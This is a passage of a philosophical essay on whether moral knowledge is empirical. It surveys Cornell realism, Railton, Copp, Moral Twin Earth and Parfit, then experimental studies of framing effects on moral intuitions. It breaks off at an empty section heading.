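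If "science" covers reflection on basic intuitions, Harris and Born disagree less than they seem to. Harris's starting point is then the kind of claim intuitionists call self-evident, and he hasn't shown that it is empirical in the sense that Sidgwick or Ross would have denied. His comparison with respect for evidence is also less helpful than it looks, because someone who ignored evidence altogether couldn't do any science, while an egoist can do excellent research on wellbeing and care only about his own.

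The egoist can even accept Harris's starting point. The worst possible misery for everyone includes his own, so he has a self-interested reason to avoid it. The comparison with health works similarly, since a patient usually already wants to get better. But morality sometimes asks people to give up some of their own wellbeing for a stranger's, and neither example explains why they should.

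## The naturalist case that moral knowledge is empirical

Sam Harris compared wellbeing with health but did not explain how anyone could observe that wellbeing matters. The Cornell realists, named for the university where Richard Boyd, David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon worked or studied, had tried to explain this in the 1980s. They think that we learn about moral properties in much the way scientists learn about things too small or too complicated to see. If they are right, reflection on moral questions is one part of an empirical inquiry.

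### Goodness as something like health

*How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd 1988) starts with the things that satisfy important human needs. Some of these needs are medical, and others are psychological or social, probably including love and friendship, control over one's own life, and making or enjoying art. Boyd thinks the things that meet these needs tend to occur together, because having some of them makes it easier to get the others. Someone with friends, for example, has help when she is ill. Democracy, education and habits of mutual respect also help to keep these things together. Boyd calls them a homeostatic cluster, by analogy with the way a body keeps its temperature steady. On his view, moral goodness is this cluster and whatever sustains it, and an action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes them.

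Boyd's model for this kind of property is health. No single feature makes a person healthy, and doctors have had to find out what health involves, sometimes with surprising results. There are also borderline cases that no discovery will settle. Boyd expects the same of goodness, so he accepts that some hard moral questions may have no answer.

If wellbeing consists in having the goods in Boyd's cluster, then "wellbeing is good" is more like "water is H₂O" than a definition. People had to discover it, and much of the evidence came from history. Nobody could learn how much people need art until some societies had enough leisure to produce it, or how democracy affects other goods until there were democracies. Boyd adds that people could see how morally peculiar slavery was only after the first democratic experiments. Enslaved people presumably knew long before then that slavery was terrible,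 though they may have had less evidence about how well a society could do without it.

Boyd presents all this as a controversial hypothesis. He wants to show that moral realism is plausible if something like it is true.

### Observation and reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers often test a principle against their judgements about particular cases, and revise whichever they are less sure of. John Rawls called the state they are aiming for reflective equilibrium. *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of Gilbert Harman's *The Nature of Morality* (1977), gives the example of the principle that if you must choose between one death and five, you should always choose the one. This seems right for a doctor who can save either one badly injured accident victim or five others. But it would also require a doctor to cut up a healthy patient and give his organs to five people who will die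 without them. Most people then reject the principle without having observed anything.

Boyd thinks scientists use reflective equilibrium too. Physicists rely on current theory to design an instrument and interpret its readings, and the readings may lead them to change the theory. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber may think "there goes a proton" without any conscious reasoning, while someone who knew no physics would see only a streak. Physicists also develop a feel for what is likely to happen that they can't fully explain. Boyd thinks moral intuitions are trained judgements of the same kind. They deserve some trust if the beliefs behind the training are roughly true, but they can't replace observation.

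Richard Boyd holds that observation plays the same role in ethics as it does in science. We observe what people need and what happens when they don't get it. He also counts introspection as observation, along with judgements about other people that draw on sympathy.

The "garbage in, garbage out" objection to coherentism also applies here, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* mentions the related charge that reflective equilibrium is morally conservative. Boyd accepts that the method works only if people start with beliefs close enough to the truth. Chemistry met this condition by luck, because the seventeenth-century guess that matter consists of particles was wrong in most details but right enough to build on. Boyd thinks ethics depended less on luck, because evolution and ordinary psychology explain why we can recognise many of our own and other people's needs.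 He therefore finds moral knowledge easier to explain than scientific knowledge.

This explains why we are good at recognising needs, but it explains why we are good at recognising *goodness* only if goodness is a matter of meeting needs. An a priorist can accept all of Boyd's psychology and still ask what justifies his view of goodness.

### Whether moral facts explain anything

Harman agreed that observation depends on theory, and that in one sense we can observe that it is wrong for children to set fire to a cat. But he thought this observation differs from a scientific one in what explains it. When a physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber and thinks a proton made it, her thought is evidence for protons because the best explanation of why she had it includes a proton that caused the trail. To explain why you think the children are doing wrong, we need only mention the burning cat and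 your moral outlook. Whether the act really is wrong seems to make no difference to the explanation. Even if the children did it because it was wrong, presumably their *belief* that it was wrong moved them.

Comparing ethics with mathematics doesn't remove the difficulty. Nobody can see the number 12, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they see, so their observations indirectly support it. Harman thought that we never need moral principles to explain what we observe.

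Sturgeon's reply uses a test that MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* explains. If a fact is irrelevant to why something happened, the same thing would have happened without that fact. But if the children hadn't been doing wrong, you probably wouldn't have thought they were. Because of supervenience, they could have been acting innocently only if something else had been different. For example, they might have been washing the cat, and then you wouldn't have condemned them. Similarly, if Hitler had not been depraved, he would have lacked the traits that led him to order the extermination of the Jews. And if slavery in the United States had been less bad, the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly.

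Moral facts don't pass this test automatically. Someone who hates children and condemns whatever they enjoy would also have condemned them for washing the cat, so the wrongness of burning the cat doesn't explain his judgement. Whether a person's moral judgements respond to moral facts is therefore partly an empirical question.

Harman might have had a different test in mind. Suppose the children did exactly what they did, with the same effects on the cat, but it wasn't wrong. You would still have thought it was. Sturgeon accepts this, but says the same is true of the physicist. If her theory were so badly mistaken that such trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still have seen the trail and thought "there goes a proton". So neither test separates moral facts from protons, since moral facts pass the first and protons fail the second.

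This is a good reply to the claim that moral facts are irrelevant to everything we observe, but it is less helpful for choosing between moral theories. Rival theories about vapour trails can make different predictions, for example about how a magnet will affect them. But an admirer of Hitler could explain the same orders by Hitler's "greatness", meaning the racism and self-importance that we call depravity, and he would predict exactly what we predict. Sturgeon can say that depravity consists in traits like these, so if the traits caused the orders, depravity did. But the orders don't show that the traits are depraved rather than great.

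A Cornell realist will say that we should test whole moral theories, not single judgements, and that some other part of the theory held by a dictator's admirer will fail. Perhaps the admirer believes that people flourish under dictators, and history shows that they don't. But he could accept the history and say that flourishing doesn't matter, and it is hard to see what further observation would correct him.

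### What is good for Lonnie

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives a more detailed account of which natural facts are facts about value. He thinks we should believe in such facts only if they don't depend on what we think about them (independence) and we can interact with them in a way that affects what we think and do (feedback).

Railton begins with what is good for one person. Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. To find out what is good for him, we imagine Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything relevant about Lonnie and the world and makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends. We then ask what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place. The answer is clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

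Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts that would lead Lonnie-Plus to choose them, such as the state of Lonnie's body, and not because of the choice itself. These facts don't depend on anyone's opinion, and they help to explain what happens next. Another traveller, Tad, is just as dehydrated but happens to want clear fluids. He drinks some and recovers, while Lonnie stays listless. If Lonnie later tries clear fluids and feels better, this feedback may lead him to want them too, even if he never learns why they helped.

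Railton's account of wellbeing competes with the view that wellbeing consists in pleasure. Critics have doubted that the idea of a fully informed person makes sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Don Loeb worries that knowing everything might drive someone mad or make him suicidally depressed, in which case his wishes would be a poor guide to anybody's good. Others think nobody could be fully informed, because a person who knew everything could not know what it is like to live in ignorance.

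On Zhuang's (2025) reconstruction, Railton's account is plausible if it helps to explain our experience and has normative force. We can test the explanations by watching what happens to people like Lonnie and Tad. But Railton relies on reflection when he rejects the simpler view that what is good for you is whatever you now want. You may want something only out of ignorance, and wanting it for that reason doesn't seem to count in its favour. He expects readers to share this judgement about what deserves to be called good without doing any research.

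### From one person's good to what is right

Railton defines a moral standard as one that counts everyone's interests equally, and the right act as roughly the one that best serves those interests overall. He thinks facts about rightness can explain social change, since a society that ignores some people's interests may be more prone to unrest.

Suppose the owners of a mine save money by using too few props in the tunnels. They give the miners' interests hardly any weight, so by Railton's standard they are acting wrongly. Miners get hurt, and they and their families grow angry, whether or not they have a theory of justice. The miners strike, and eventually the government makes the owners use more props. A generation later, most people think any decent employer provides safe tunnels. If this is how it happened, the wrongness of the owners' earlier conduct helps to explain both the strike and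 the change in moral opinion. Historians could check the explanation by comparing this mine with others.

But how much trouble people cause depends on their power as well as their interests. The miners could stop work, but young children and small minorities can be treated terribly without being able to threaten anyone. The owners can also make a lot of trouble when they lose a privilege. Railton can accept this, because he thinks existing moralities may be wrong in quite general ways. But when we say that children were wronged even though no unrest followed, we are assuming that their interests count as much as other people's, which we didn't learn from the unrest.

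Railton also gives up the common expectation that everyone has some reason to do what is right. He thinks that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve his ends. If promoting a stranger's wellbeing wouldn't serve someone's ends, he has no reason to do it, even though it is right. Hume's "sensible knave" is honest only when it benefits him. Railton's version of the knave can sincerely admit that his attitude is unjust and ask "But what is that to me?" without misunderstanding anything.

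### Copp's argument from defeaters

Cornell realists try to show that experience can support moral beliefs. Copp (2003), in *Why naturalism?*, asks whether experience can count against them. He calls a claim strongly a priori if there could be no empirical evidence against it. He thinks naturalists and non-naturalists disagree mainly about whether any synthetic claim that something has a moral property is strongly a priori. His argument that none is depends on defeaters, which are considerations that remove or weaken a person's justification. In outline:

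1. If a synthetic moral claim is strongly a priori, no possible experience could give anyone a reason to doubt it.
2. For every synthetic moral claim, some possible experience could give someone a reason to doubt it.
3. So no synthetic moral claim is strongly a priori.

If "promises ought to be kept" states a pro tanto duty, seeing someone break a promise to rescue a drowning toddler is no evidence against it, because the duty can be outweighed. Finding out that promises often make people unhappy may not be evidence against it either. It would be if we ought to keep promises only because doing so is useful, but Ross denied that.

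Indirect evidence is more of a threat. Suppose you learn that the people whose moral judgement you have most reason to trust have thought about promises for years and concluded that there is no such duty. Or suppose you learn that before you read Ross, someone gave you a drug that makes any rule seem self-evident. In either case you should become less confident, so premise 2 seems true even of this claim.

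An a priorist can accept Copp's conclusion if, like most philosophers, she thinks a priori justification is defeasible. Learning about the drug may remove your justification for believing promises ought to be kept, but that doesn't make the original justification empirical, any more than it would with a mathematical proof. Copp might say that his argument is only about synthetic claims, but then he needs to explain why being open to this sort of doubt makes synthetic claims empirical if it doesn't make analytic claims empirical.

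Being justified only as long as you have no evidence of being drugged doesn't make your justification depend on experience, because lacking a reason for doubt is different from having evidence. For example, a mathematician can trust her proof without first taking a blood test.

Copp's argument is more of a problem for philosophers who want a priori justification to protect moral beliefs from experience. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chudnoff lists immunity to some kinds of defeat among the possible benefits of a priori justification. Kant wanted something like this, because he thought that morals were open to corruption unless people grasped their basis in reason. Given Copp's argument, Kant can still say that some evidence is irrelevant, such as how rarely people do their duty, but not that no evidence could properly shake someone's confidence.

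*A critique of a priori moral knowledge*, a thesis on Sidgwick, Michael Smith and others, argues that their principles are either too indeterminate to serve their purpose or not knowable a priori. Sidgwick found "promises ought to be kept" too vague, and we may need to know how promising works in practice before we can make it precise. An a priorist could reply that her definition of a priori knowledge allows any experience needed to understand a claim. That reply is plausible for knowing what a promise is, but less so for knowing which excuses people abuse.

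### Moral Twin Earth

Boyd needs to explain how "good" can refer to a cluster of goods that most people have never thought of as a cluster. He says that a word refers to whatever property regulates its use in such a way that, over time, people tend to say roughly true things about that property. Newton's followers were badly wrong about space and time but were still talking about mass. Likewise, most people may have been wrong to think that goodness depends on God's will and still have been talking about the cluster.

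Hilary Putnam illustrated this kind of theory with Twin Earth, a planet where a different substance, XYZ, fills the lakes and comes out of the taps. People there call it "water", but their word refers to XYZ and ours refers to H₂O. So we aren't disagreeing with them when we say "water is H₂O" and they say "water is XYZ".

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected in 1991 that moral words don't work like this. Suppose that on Earth, the property that regulates our use of "right" is having the best consequences. On Moral Twin Earth, people also use "right" to guide their conduct and to praise one another, but the property that regulates their use is conformity to duties like Ross's. A visitor from Earth says it would be right to break a promise to produce slightly more good, and a local says it wouldn't. On Boyd's theory, both could be speaking the truth about different properties. But they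 seem to disagree about what is right, which suggests that they mean the same thing by the word.

Naturalists have several replies. Janice Dowell argues that we have no special authority about what words mean in a language that nobody speaks. Wisdom thinks our intuitions about both planets are too unstable to support any conclusion. People can also disagree about what to do while using a word in different senses, just as two people can disagree about where to eat even if they mean different things by "tasty". But a naturalist who gives this last reply must accept that two people can disagree morally without either being mistaken about any moral fact.

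Brink instead changed the theory, proposing that moral words refer to whatever properties we need in order to justify people's characters, actions and institutions to one another. The visitor and the local could then be talking about the same thing, and one of them could be wrong. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) objects that Brink's proposal commits him to anti-realism about truth, which fits badly with moral realism.

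The objection also bears on how we could know moral facts. If a moral word refers to whatever regulates its use, we can find out what it refers to by studying how people use it. If it doesn't, naturalists need another way to tell which natural facts are the moral ones.

### Parfit on natural and normative facts

Derek Parfit thought this search was bound to fail because he believed natural and normative facts were too different in kind to be the same, just as a river couldn't turn out to be a sonnet. On his view, the natural fact that an act would relieve a stranger's pain couldn't be the same as the normative fact that this gives you a reason to do it.

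Railton responds by denying that moral facts must give everyone reasons. Most of us have ends that morality serves, so we usually have reason to care about moral facts, and he thinks that may be enough to justify our concern with them. Richard Joyce replies that by "morality" people mean something that does give everyone reasons. If he is right and no natural fact does this, naturalists should become error theorists.

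Mark Schroeder tries to keep the authority by identifying reasons themselves with natural facts. Roughly, he thinks you have a reason to do something if it would help to satisfy one of your desires. He thinks reasons only seem too different from natural facts to be identical to them, because no conceptual truths connect the two, much as the ordinary concept of water doesn't include hydrogen. David Enoch answers that if no conceptual truths connect them, the simplest explanation is that they are two kinds of fact.

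The comparison with water doesn't settle this. Parfit accepted that water is H₂O, but he thought that the concept of water leaves open what water is made of, so chemists could discover it. He thought that the concept of a reason leaves no such question open. Naturalists who think that normative concepts work like job descriptions, as Railton does, believe that it leaves one open too. Both sides rely on their understanding of a concept, and no experiment on reasons could show who is right.

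Schroeder's view also makes it hard to show that everyone has a reason to promote a stranger's wellbeing. He argues that some reasons belong to everyone because the actions they support would help satisfy any desire at all. It isn't obvious how promoting a stranger's wellbeing could help satisfy the knave's desires.

### Smith and the link to descriptive terms

Michael Smith argues that even naturalists who compare goodness with water need some a priori link between moral and descriptive terms. The comparison itself suggests why:

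1. Chemists could discover that water is H₂O only because they could already pick out water, for example as the stuff that fills lakes and quenches thirst.
2. So anyone who understands "water" can know a priori that if a single kind of stuff fits the description, that stuff is water.
3. Similarly, nobody could discover which natural property rightness is without some way of picking out rightness.
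4. So some description of what rightness does, or of what it is like, must be linked to "right" a priori.

Boyd would reject step 2. He thinks causal contact with water was enough for people to talk about it, and that any description they relied on could have turned out wrong. He doubts that there are any significant conceptual truths.

But Boyd also says that we recognise moral words in other languages by their connection with human good and harm. If a tribe had a word that they applied to all and only objects with an even number of sides, and never used in praising anyone or giving advice, no discovery about what causes them to use it would persuade us to translate it as "morally good". Smith can say that we know this by understanding "good", while Boyd can say that we are following a rule of translation that has worked well so far. Boyd would then have to allow that we might one day find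 a moral vocabulary unconnected with anyone's good or harm, which is hard to imagine.

The link could also help Boyd answer the Moral Twin Earth objection. If a word counts as moral only because people use it to discuss human good and harm, and people on Moral Twin Earth have the same needs as we do, perhaps the same cluster of properties regulates their moral words and ours. But then the link would largely determine what moral words refer to, which Boyd wanted causes to do.

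### How much a priori reasoning naturalists keep

Of these naturalists, Boyd leaves the least room for a priori knowledge. He thinks all our important methods of inquiry, except perhaps the rules of deductive logic, are reliable only because our background theories happen to be roughly true. So he can't treat even reflective equilibrium as a method we know a priori to be good.

In *Ethical naturalism*, Sturgeon (2006) likewise holds that we can study ethical facts empirically and that ethical words need no analytic definitions. He accepts supervenience because he is a naturalist, not as an a priori principle, and he sees no reason for non-naturalists to accept it. Most other naturalists of this kind allow a few conceptual truths, such as that if helping someone is morally required, it isn't morally forbidden, but no one can learn from these whether to help.

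Railton says that moral inquiry is continuous with empirical inquiry, and that philosophers have steadily undermined the idea that reason alone yields substantive conclusions. He offers his definitions as proposals that we may revise if others prove more useful. Even so, he relies on reflection to decide which proposals are worth testing. Copp needs to reject only strongly a priori moral claims, so he could accept, as could Ross, that reflection can justify a moral belief until contrary evidence turns up.

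Smith keeps an a priori link between moral and descriptive terms, and Jackson goes further and treats the whole network of moral platitudes as a definition. Both hold that we still need experience to find out what particular acts are like.

None of these naturalists has described an observation that would show that a stranger's interests count as much as one's own. Boyd can point to evidence that people do better in societies that treat them as equals, and Railton can point to the trouble that follows when societies don't. But a mine owner who is sure his miners will never strike could accept all this evidence and still leave the tunnels unsafe.

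## Whether moral intuitions are reliable

If we know that a mine owner is wrong to leave his tunnels unsafe, we probably know it at least partly by reflection, so it matters how often reflection produces false beliefs. This is hard to find out because we can check a moral intuition only against other moral beliefs. Critics therefore look for indirect signs of unreliability, such as disagreement among careful people or verdicts that change with the wording of a question. Some also doubt that an intuition could be connected with a moral fact at all.

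### Disagreement about principles

None of the principles on which intuitionists have built their theories is accepted by everyone who understands it, as we might expect if people could know it just by understanding it. Audi's definition of self-evidence allows for this, because a person can have a justification and fail to use it, but we still need to know why so many people fail. Bedke mentions an older intuitionist, Samuel Clarke, who in 1706 blamed stupidity, corruption and perverseness. John Balguy admitted in 1728 that plain truths had been doubted "even by philosophers and men of letters". Price thought that an intuition could be faint as well as clear. None of this does much to explain Sidgwick's disagreement, since he was neither stupid nor hasty, and a defender of a false principle could say the same about the people who reject it.

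A better reply is that people disagree about basic principles less than they seem to. Two people who argue about boiling lobsters alive may both think that causing pain is wrong and disagree only about whether lobsters feel any. Other disputes are about how much weight each consideration has. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a large man off a footbridge into its path. People who disagree about whether to push him can agree that saving the five counts in favour and that killing him counts against. Ross never thought that the weights of his duties were self-evident, so this dispute doesn't undermine his view.

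Some disagreements don't fit either description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who agree that capital punishment deters nobody. One still supports it because he thinks death is the fitting punishment for certain crimes. If the other thinks fittingness counts for nothing, they disagree about what matters, not just about how much it matters. The encyclopedia also cites evidence that people everywhere value benevolence, fairness and loyalty, and that everyone would agree you should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning toddler. But it gives a case where that agreement might not hold, in which the toddler comes from a despised tribe. Hardly anyone has denied that we have reason to help *some* people, but the claim that everyone has some reason to promote *anyone's* wellbeing is more controversial than the near-universal approval of benevolence suggests.

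Some philosophers conclude that there are no moral facts, because this would best explain why moral disputes last so long. They have to rule out other explanations, such as self-interest, ideology and the difficulty of the questions. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argue that these can't explain all moral disagreement. Even if they are right, philosophers have argued about free will for just as long, and few conclude that there is no fact about whether anyone has it.

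People can also disagree in their judgements without having different intuitions. For example, it probably still seems wrong to many consequentialists to cut up a healthy patient for his organs, although they have persuaded themselves that it would be right. Huemer accepts that some moral intuitions do vary. He attributes this to culture, evolution, self-interest and strong emotion, and puts more trust in formal intuitions, such as the one that makes us sure apples must be better than plums if they are better than pears and pears are better than plums.

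### When a dissenter is a peer

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares having an intuition that differs from someone else's to picking a thermometer at random from a box of a hundred when you know that some are faulty. Bedke thinks the comparison goes too far, because you don't always lose your justification for believing what you see when somebody tells you it looks different to her. Whether you do depends partly on whether she is your peer, meaning someone as likely as you to be right. Sidgwick's test of expert agreement relied on the same idea.

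Audi and Enoch point out that someone's failure to share your intuition can be evidence that she is not your epistemic peer. If a friend with normal eyesight said she couldn't see the table you were both sitting at, you would think something was wrong with her rather than doubt that the table was there. Most of us respond to a consistent neo-Nazi in the same way. But he can dismiss us on the same grounds, so this argument is more convincing when we have some other reason to distrust the dissenter. Slave owners, for example, had a financial motive for thinking slavery permissible.

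Ross had no such reason to distrust Sidgwick, so he should probably have been less sure that the duty to keep promises was self-evident. He had less reason to doubt the duty itself, since Sidgwick also thought that people should usually keep their promises and only wanted a justification for it.

### Wording and order

An intuition is suspect if it changes when nothing morally relevant has changed. Psychologists call such a change a framing effect. *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996) describes a study in which people considered dilemmas where one group or another would die. Half the participants read about killing and half about saving, but the outcomes were the same. On average, people slightly agreed with diverting a trolley when the question mentioned the five who would be saved, and slightly disagreed when it mentioned the one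 who would die. In a second study, people approved of an action more strongly when its dilemma came first in a series of three than when it came last.

The effect of wording is more worrying than the effect of order, because a change of order can give people something new to think about. Someone who has just decided that it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge may have found a reason to doubt that it is right to divert a trolley towards somebody else. If she considers the trolley first, she hasn't yet thought of that reason. But "five will be saved" and "one will die" both describe an outcome that the participants already knew.

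Most early experiments of this kind tested students and other people without philosophical training. Defenders of intuition replied that we should trust the intuitions of experts, as we do in mathematics. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of the cases influenced philosophers as much as it influenced other academics. *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a second study, of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, and either pushing a man in front of it or dropping him through a trapdoor.

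The participants then chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, 800 people were expected to die of a disease. One response would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. Other participants read about the same responses described by how many people would die. Among the philosophers, 32 per cent preferred the gamble when the description gave the number saved, and 79 per cent did when it gave the number who would die.

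Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to think about different ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This group took about twice as long to answer, but the effects were just as large. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on these very problems or had held stable opinions about them before the experiment.

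One result from 2012 was not replicated in the larger study. In 2012, 62 per cent of philosophers who saw the cases in one order accepted the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw them in the other order. In the larger study the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The order of the cases clearly affected philosophers' verdicts about the cases, but it is doubtful that it affected which principles they accepted.

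### Philosophers and the first person

*Moral intuitions* (Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, 2013) reports responses to a story by Bernard Williams. A traveller in South America comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers, and the captain offers to let the other nineteen go if the traveller shoots one himself. The traveller was "you" in some participants' version and "Jim" in others'. The 40 undergraduates were more likely to say that Jim had to shoot than that they did, and the opposite was true of the 62 philosophers. In a trolley case, 89 per cent of philosophers thought that they themselves could permissibly throw the switch, but 64 per cent thought that "John" could.

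| Judgement | Who judged | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing and diverting are equally good or bad | All participants | 24% (diverting first) | 45% (pushing first) |
| Pushing or dropping is as good or bad as diverting | Ethics specialists | 26% (diverting first) | 56% (diverting second) |
| The gamble is better | Philosophers | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| The gamble is better | Other academics | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |
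| The traveller must shoot | Philosophers | 36% ("you") | 9% ("Jim") |
| The traveller must shoot | Undergraduates | 19% ("you") | 53% ("Jim") |

The result about "you" and "Jim" now looks doubtful. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say that a follow-up study by Tobia, Gretchen Chapman and Stich replicated it, but Bedke lists that study as a failure to replicate. Horvath and Wiegmann (2022), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In a 2021 summary, they say that the difference between "you" and a third person is probably not a real effect in either group. Even if the effect is real, it may not be a bias. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, points out that you know much more about your own motives and abilities than about Jim's, which could matter morally.

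Across the five scenarios combined, Horvath and Wiegmann found that framing influenced both philosophers and laypeople, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. When the scenarios were considered individually, philosophers showed a clear effect only in the choice between a certain and a risky rescue programme. Laypeople were also more willing to divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. Philosophers showed no clear effect in this case, so training may sometimes help. But Wiegmann acknowledged that the effect among laypeople would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of tests. Horvath and Wiegmann add that armchair reflection cannot show in which cases philosophers do better.

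Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, separates two kinds of finding that psychologists used to treat together as evidence that barely noticeable influences easily change our judgements. Framing effects come from how a question is worded, while priming effects would come from incidental cues, such as a smell in the room affecting how harshly someone judges a lie. Knobe thinks the evidence for framing has held up but the evidence for priming hasn't. So we have good reason to worry about how the wording of a dilemma affects our moral intuitions, but much less reason to worry about cues such as the cleanliness of the room.

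### How much instability is too much

Sinnott-Armstrong uses framing effects to argue against intuitionism. In slightly simplified form, his argument is this:

1. If we ought to know that our moral intuitions are unreliable in certain circumstances, then in those circumstances they don't justify beliefs without confirmation from other beliefs.
2. Moral intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where they are subject to framing effects.
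3. They are subject to framing effects in many circumstances, and we ought to know this.
4. So in many circumstances, moral intuitions don't justify beliefs without confirmation from other beliefs.

He then concludes more generally that an informed person should assign a large probability of error to any moral intuition, unless she has a special reason to exempt it.

Demaree-Cotton objects that step 2 ignores the size of the effects. If 90 per cent of people call an act right under one description and 20 per cent under another, about 70 per cent would have changed their minds. In the studies she collected, the average shift was about 20 per cent, so about 80 per cent of people would have given the same answer either way. By comparison, Sinnott-Armstrong's example of too much unreliability was a 45 per cent chance of error.

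McDonald, Graves and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, criticise this calculation in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021) for leaving out many studies and hiding differences between people and between kinds of judgement. They combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, looking only at descriptions that stress good or bad outcomes. In experiments that showed each person one version, the average effect was half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much answers vary). Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 0.22 standard deviations, which is small but not zero.

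The 80 per cent figure also doesn't measure how often people's judgements are correct. If some people switch from "right" to "wrong" while others switch from "wrong" to "right", the overall difference will be smaller than the number who switched. But suppose that exactly one person in five switches. Each of them must be mistaken under one of the two descriptions, so if the descriptions are equally common, framing accounts for an error in one judgement in ten. The other four may be consistently correct or consistently mistaken. A neo-Nazi, for example, might give the same answers however the questions were worded. These experiments can therefore establish only a minimum rate of error.

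Sinnott-Armstrong's generalisation is harder to defend than his argument about particular circumstances. Most of the experiments use strange dilemmas that people find difficult. Russ Shafer-Landau says no change of wording would shake his belief that it is wrong to torture and humiliate a child for fun. Bedke notes that we also know about framing effects in other subjects, but don't conclude that all our judgements there are unreliable.

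Sinnott-Armstrong can answer that checking that an intuition belongs to a stable group gives it the confirmation he asks for. Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow reply that removing a doubt about a belief isn't the same as supporting it. Suppose a mathematician who has just proved a theorem hears that someone may have drugged her coffee, and a blood test then shows that nobody did. The test restores her confidence in the theorem, but her reason for believing it is still the proof. Similarly, nobody could infer that torture is wrong from the premise that framing effects are weak in cases like this. So the experiments may give us a reason to check some intuitions, but they don't show that intuitions never justify beliefs by themselves.

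### Whether a consideration counts at all

The moral principles that Ross claimed were self-evident concern only what counts for or against an act. Stratton-Lake predicted that framing would not affect intuitions about these principles. He found it hard to imagine anyone denying that an innocent person's death counts against an act, whatever they thought about the act as a whole.

Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, tested this prediction in six online experiments with between 98 and 320 participants each. People read trolley cases and said whether they agreed that one death counted against acting and that saving five counted in favour. Most agreed, but between 6 and 40 per cent disagreed, depending on the question. Whether the person in the story was "you" or "Abigail" made no detectable difference, and the effects of order were mostly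 small. In one experiment, about a fifth thought that saving five people counted in favour of diverting a trolley or of pushing a man in front of it, but not both.

The people who disagreed may have thought the question was about what to do overall. Andow tried to rule this out in his last experiment by asking whether saving the five was "at least one moral reason" to act. Of the people who saw the case of diverting a trolley first, 93 per cent agreed, compared with 75 per cent of those who saw it after the case of pushing a man.

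In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh (2021) reran two of Andow's experiments with 427 and 399 people. Some answered the original questions, while others first said what the person in the story should do and then considered each effect of the act separately. With these added steps, agreement rose from 70 to 90 per cent in the first experiment and from 66 to 87 per cent in the second, and the order of the cases no longer affected the answers. A similar share of people correctly worked out which of three people was shortest from two sentences about their heights.

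This suggests that much of the disagreement was misunderstanding. But Dabbagh's new question described a death as "a negative aspect" of the act before asking whether the death counted against the act, and someone who accepts that description can hardly answer no. He also gave these participants only two answers to choose from instead of six. A fairer test would explain the difference between one reason and an overall verdict without telling participants what the reasons are.

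Still, these results are better for Ross than the studies of overall verdicts. They also bear on the claim about wellbeing, since anyone who thinks that saving five strangers counts in favour of an act accepts something close to a reason to promote a stranger's wellbeing. However, as Andow notes, deaths are easy cases. Intuitions about subtler considerations may be less stable.

### Greene and Singer against deontology

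Joshua Greene and Peter Singer think that some moral intuitions deserve much less trust than others. Greene scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. Regions associated with emotion were more active in people who gave typically deontological answers, such as that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge, while regions associated with deliberation were more active in those who gave consequentialist answers. In a later experiment, a distracting task slowed people's consequentialist answers but not their deontological ones.

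A fast or emotional response can still be correct, so Greene and Singer need a further argument. One version goes like this:

1. People object to pushing the man, but not to diverting the trolley, because pushing someone is up close and personal.
2. Whether a killing is up close and personal makes no moral difference.
3. So the intuition that pushing is worse responds to something morally irrelevant, and we shouldn't rely on it.

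Selim Berker replied in 2009 that no brain scan could establish step 2, because it is a moral claim that we accept on reflection. Once we have accepted it, the scans add little to the argument, since we could have learned from a questionnaire that people react to physical contact.

The argument may still be sound, because we can use one intuition to correct another, just as we use touch to correct the bent look of a stick in water. But if Greene and Singer rely on intuition in step 2, they can't also claim that science has discredited intuition in general.

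Step 1 is only partly true. On Schwitzgebel and Cushman's scale, where 7 is extremely bad, people on average rated pushing the man 5.3, dropping him through a trapdoor 4.5, and diverting the boxcar 3.7. Eliminating physical contact therefore removes only half the difference between pushing and diverting. The other half may arise because the man on the bridge is used as a means of stopping the boxcar, which about 60 per cent of the philosophers in the study thought made a killing worse. Anyone who calls that irrelevant too must reject the doctrine of double effect, not just discount squeamishness about touching people.

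Greene and Singer also say that natural selection gave us our deontological intuitions because they were useful to our ancestors, not because they were true. But a consequentialist needs the intuition that five deaths are worse than one, and natural selection could also explain why we care about people's deaths.

### Facts that cause nothing

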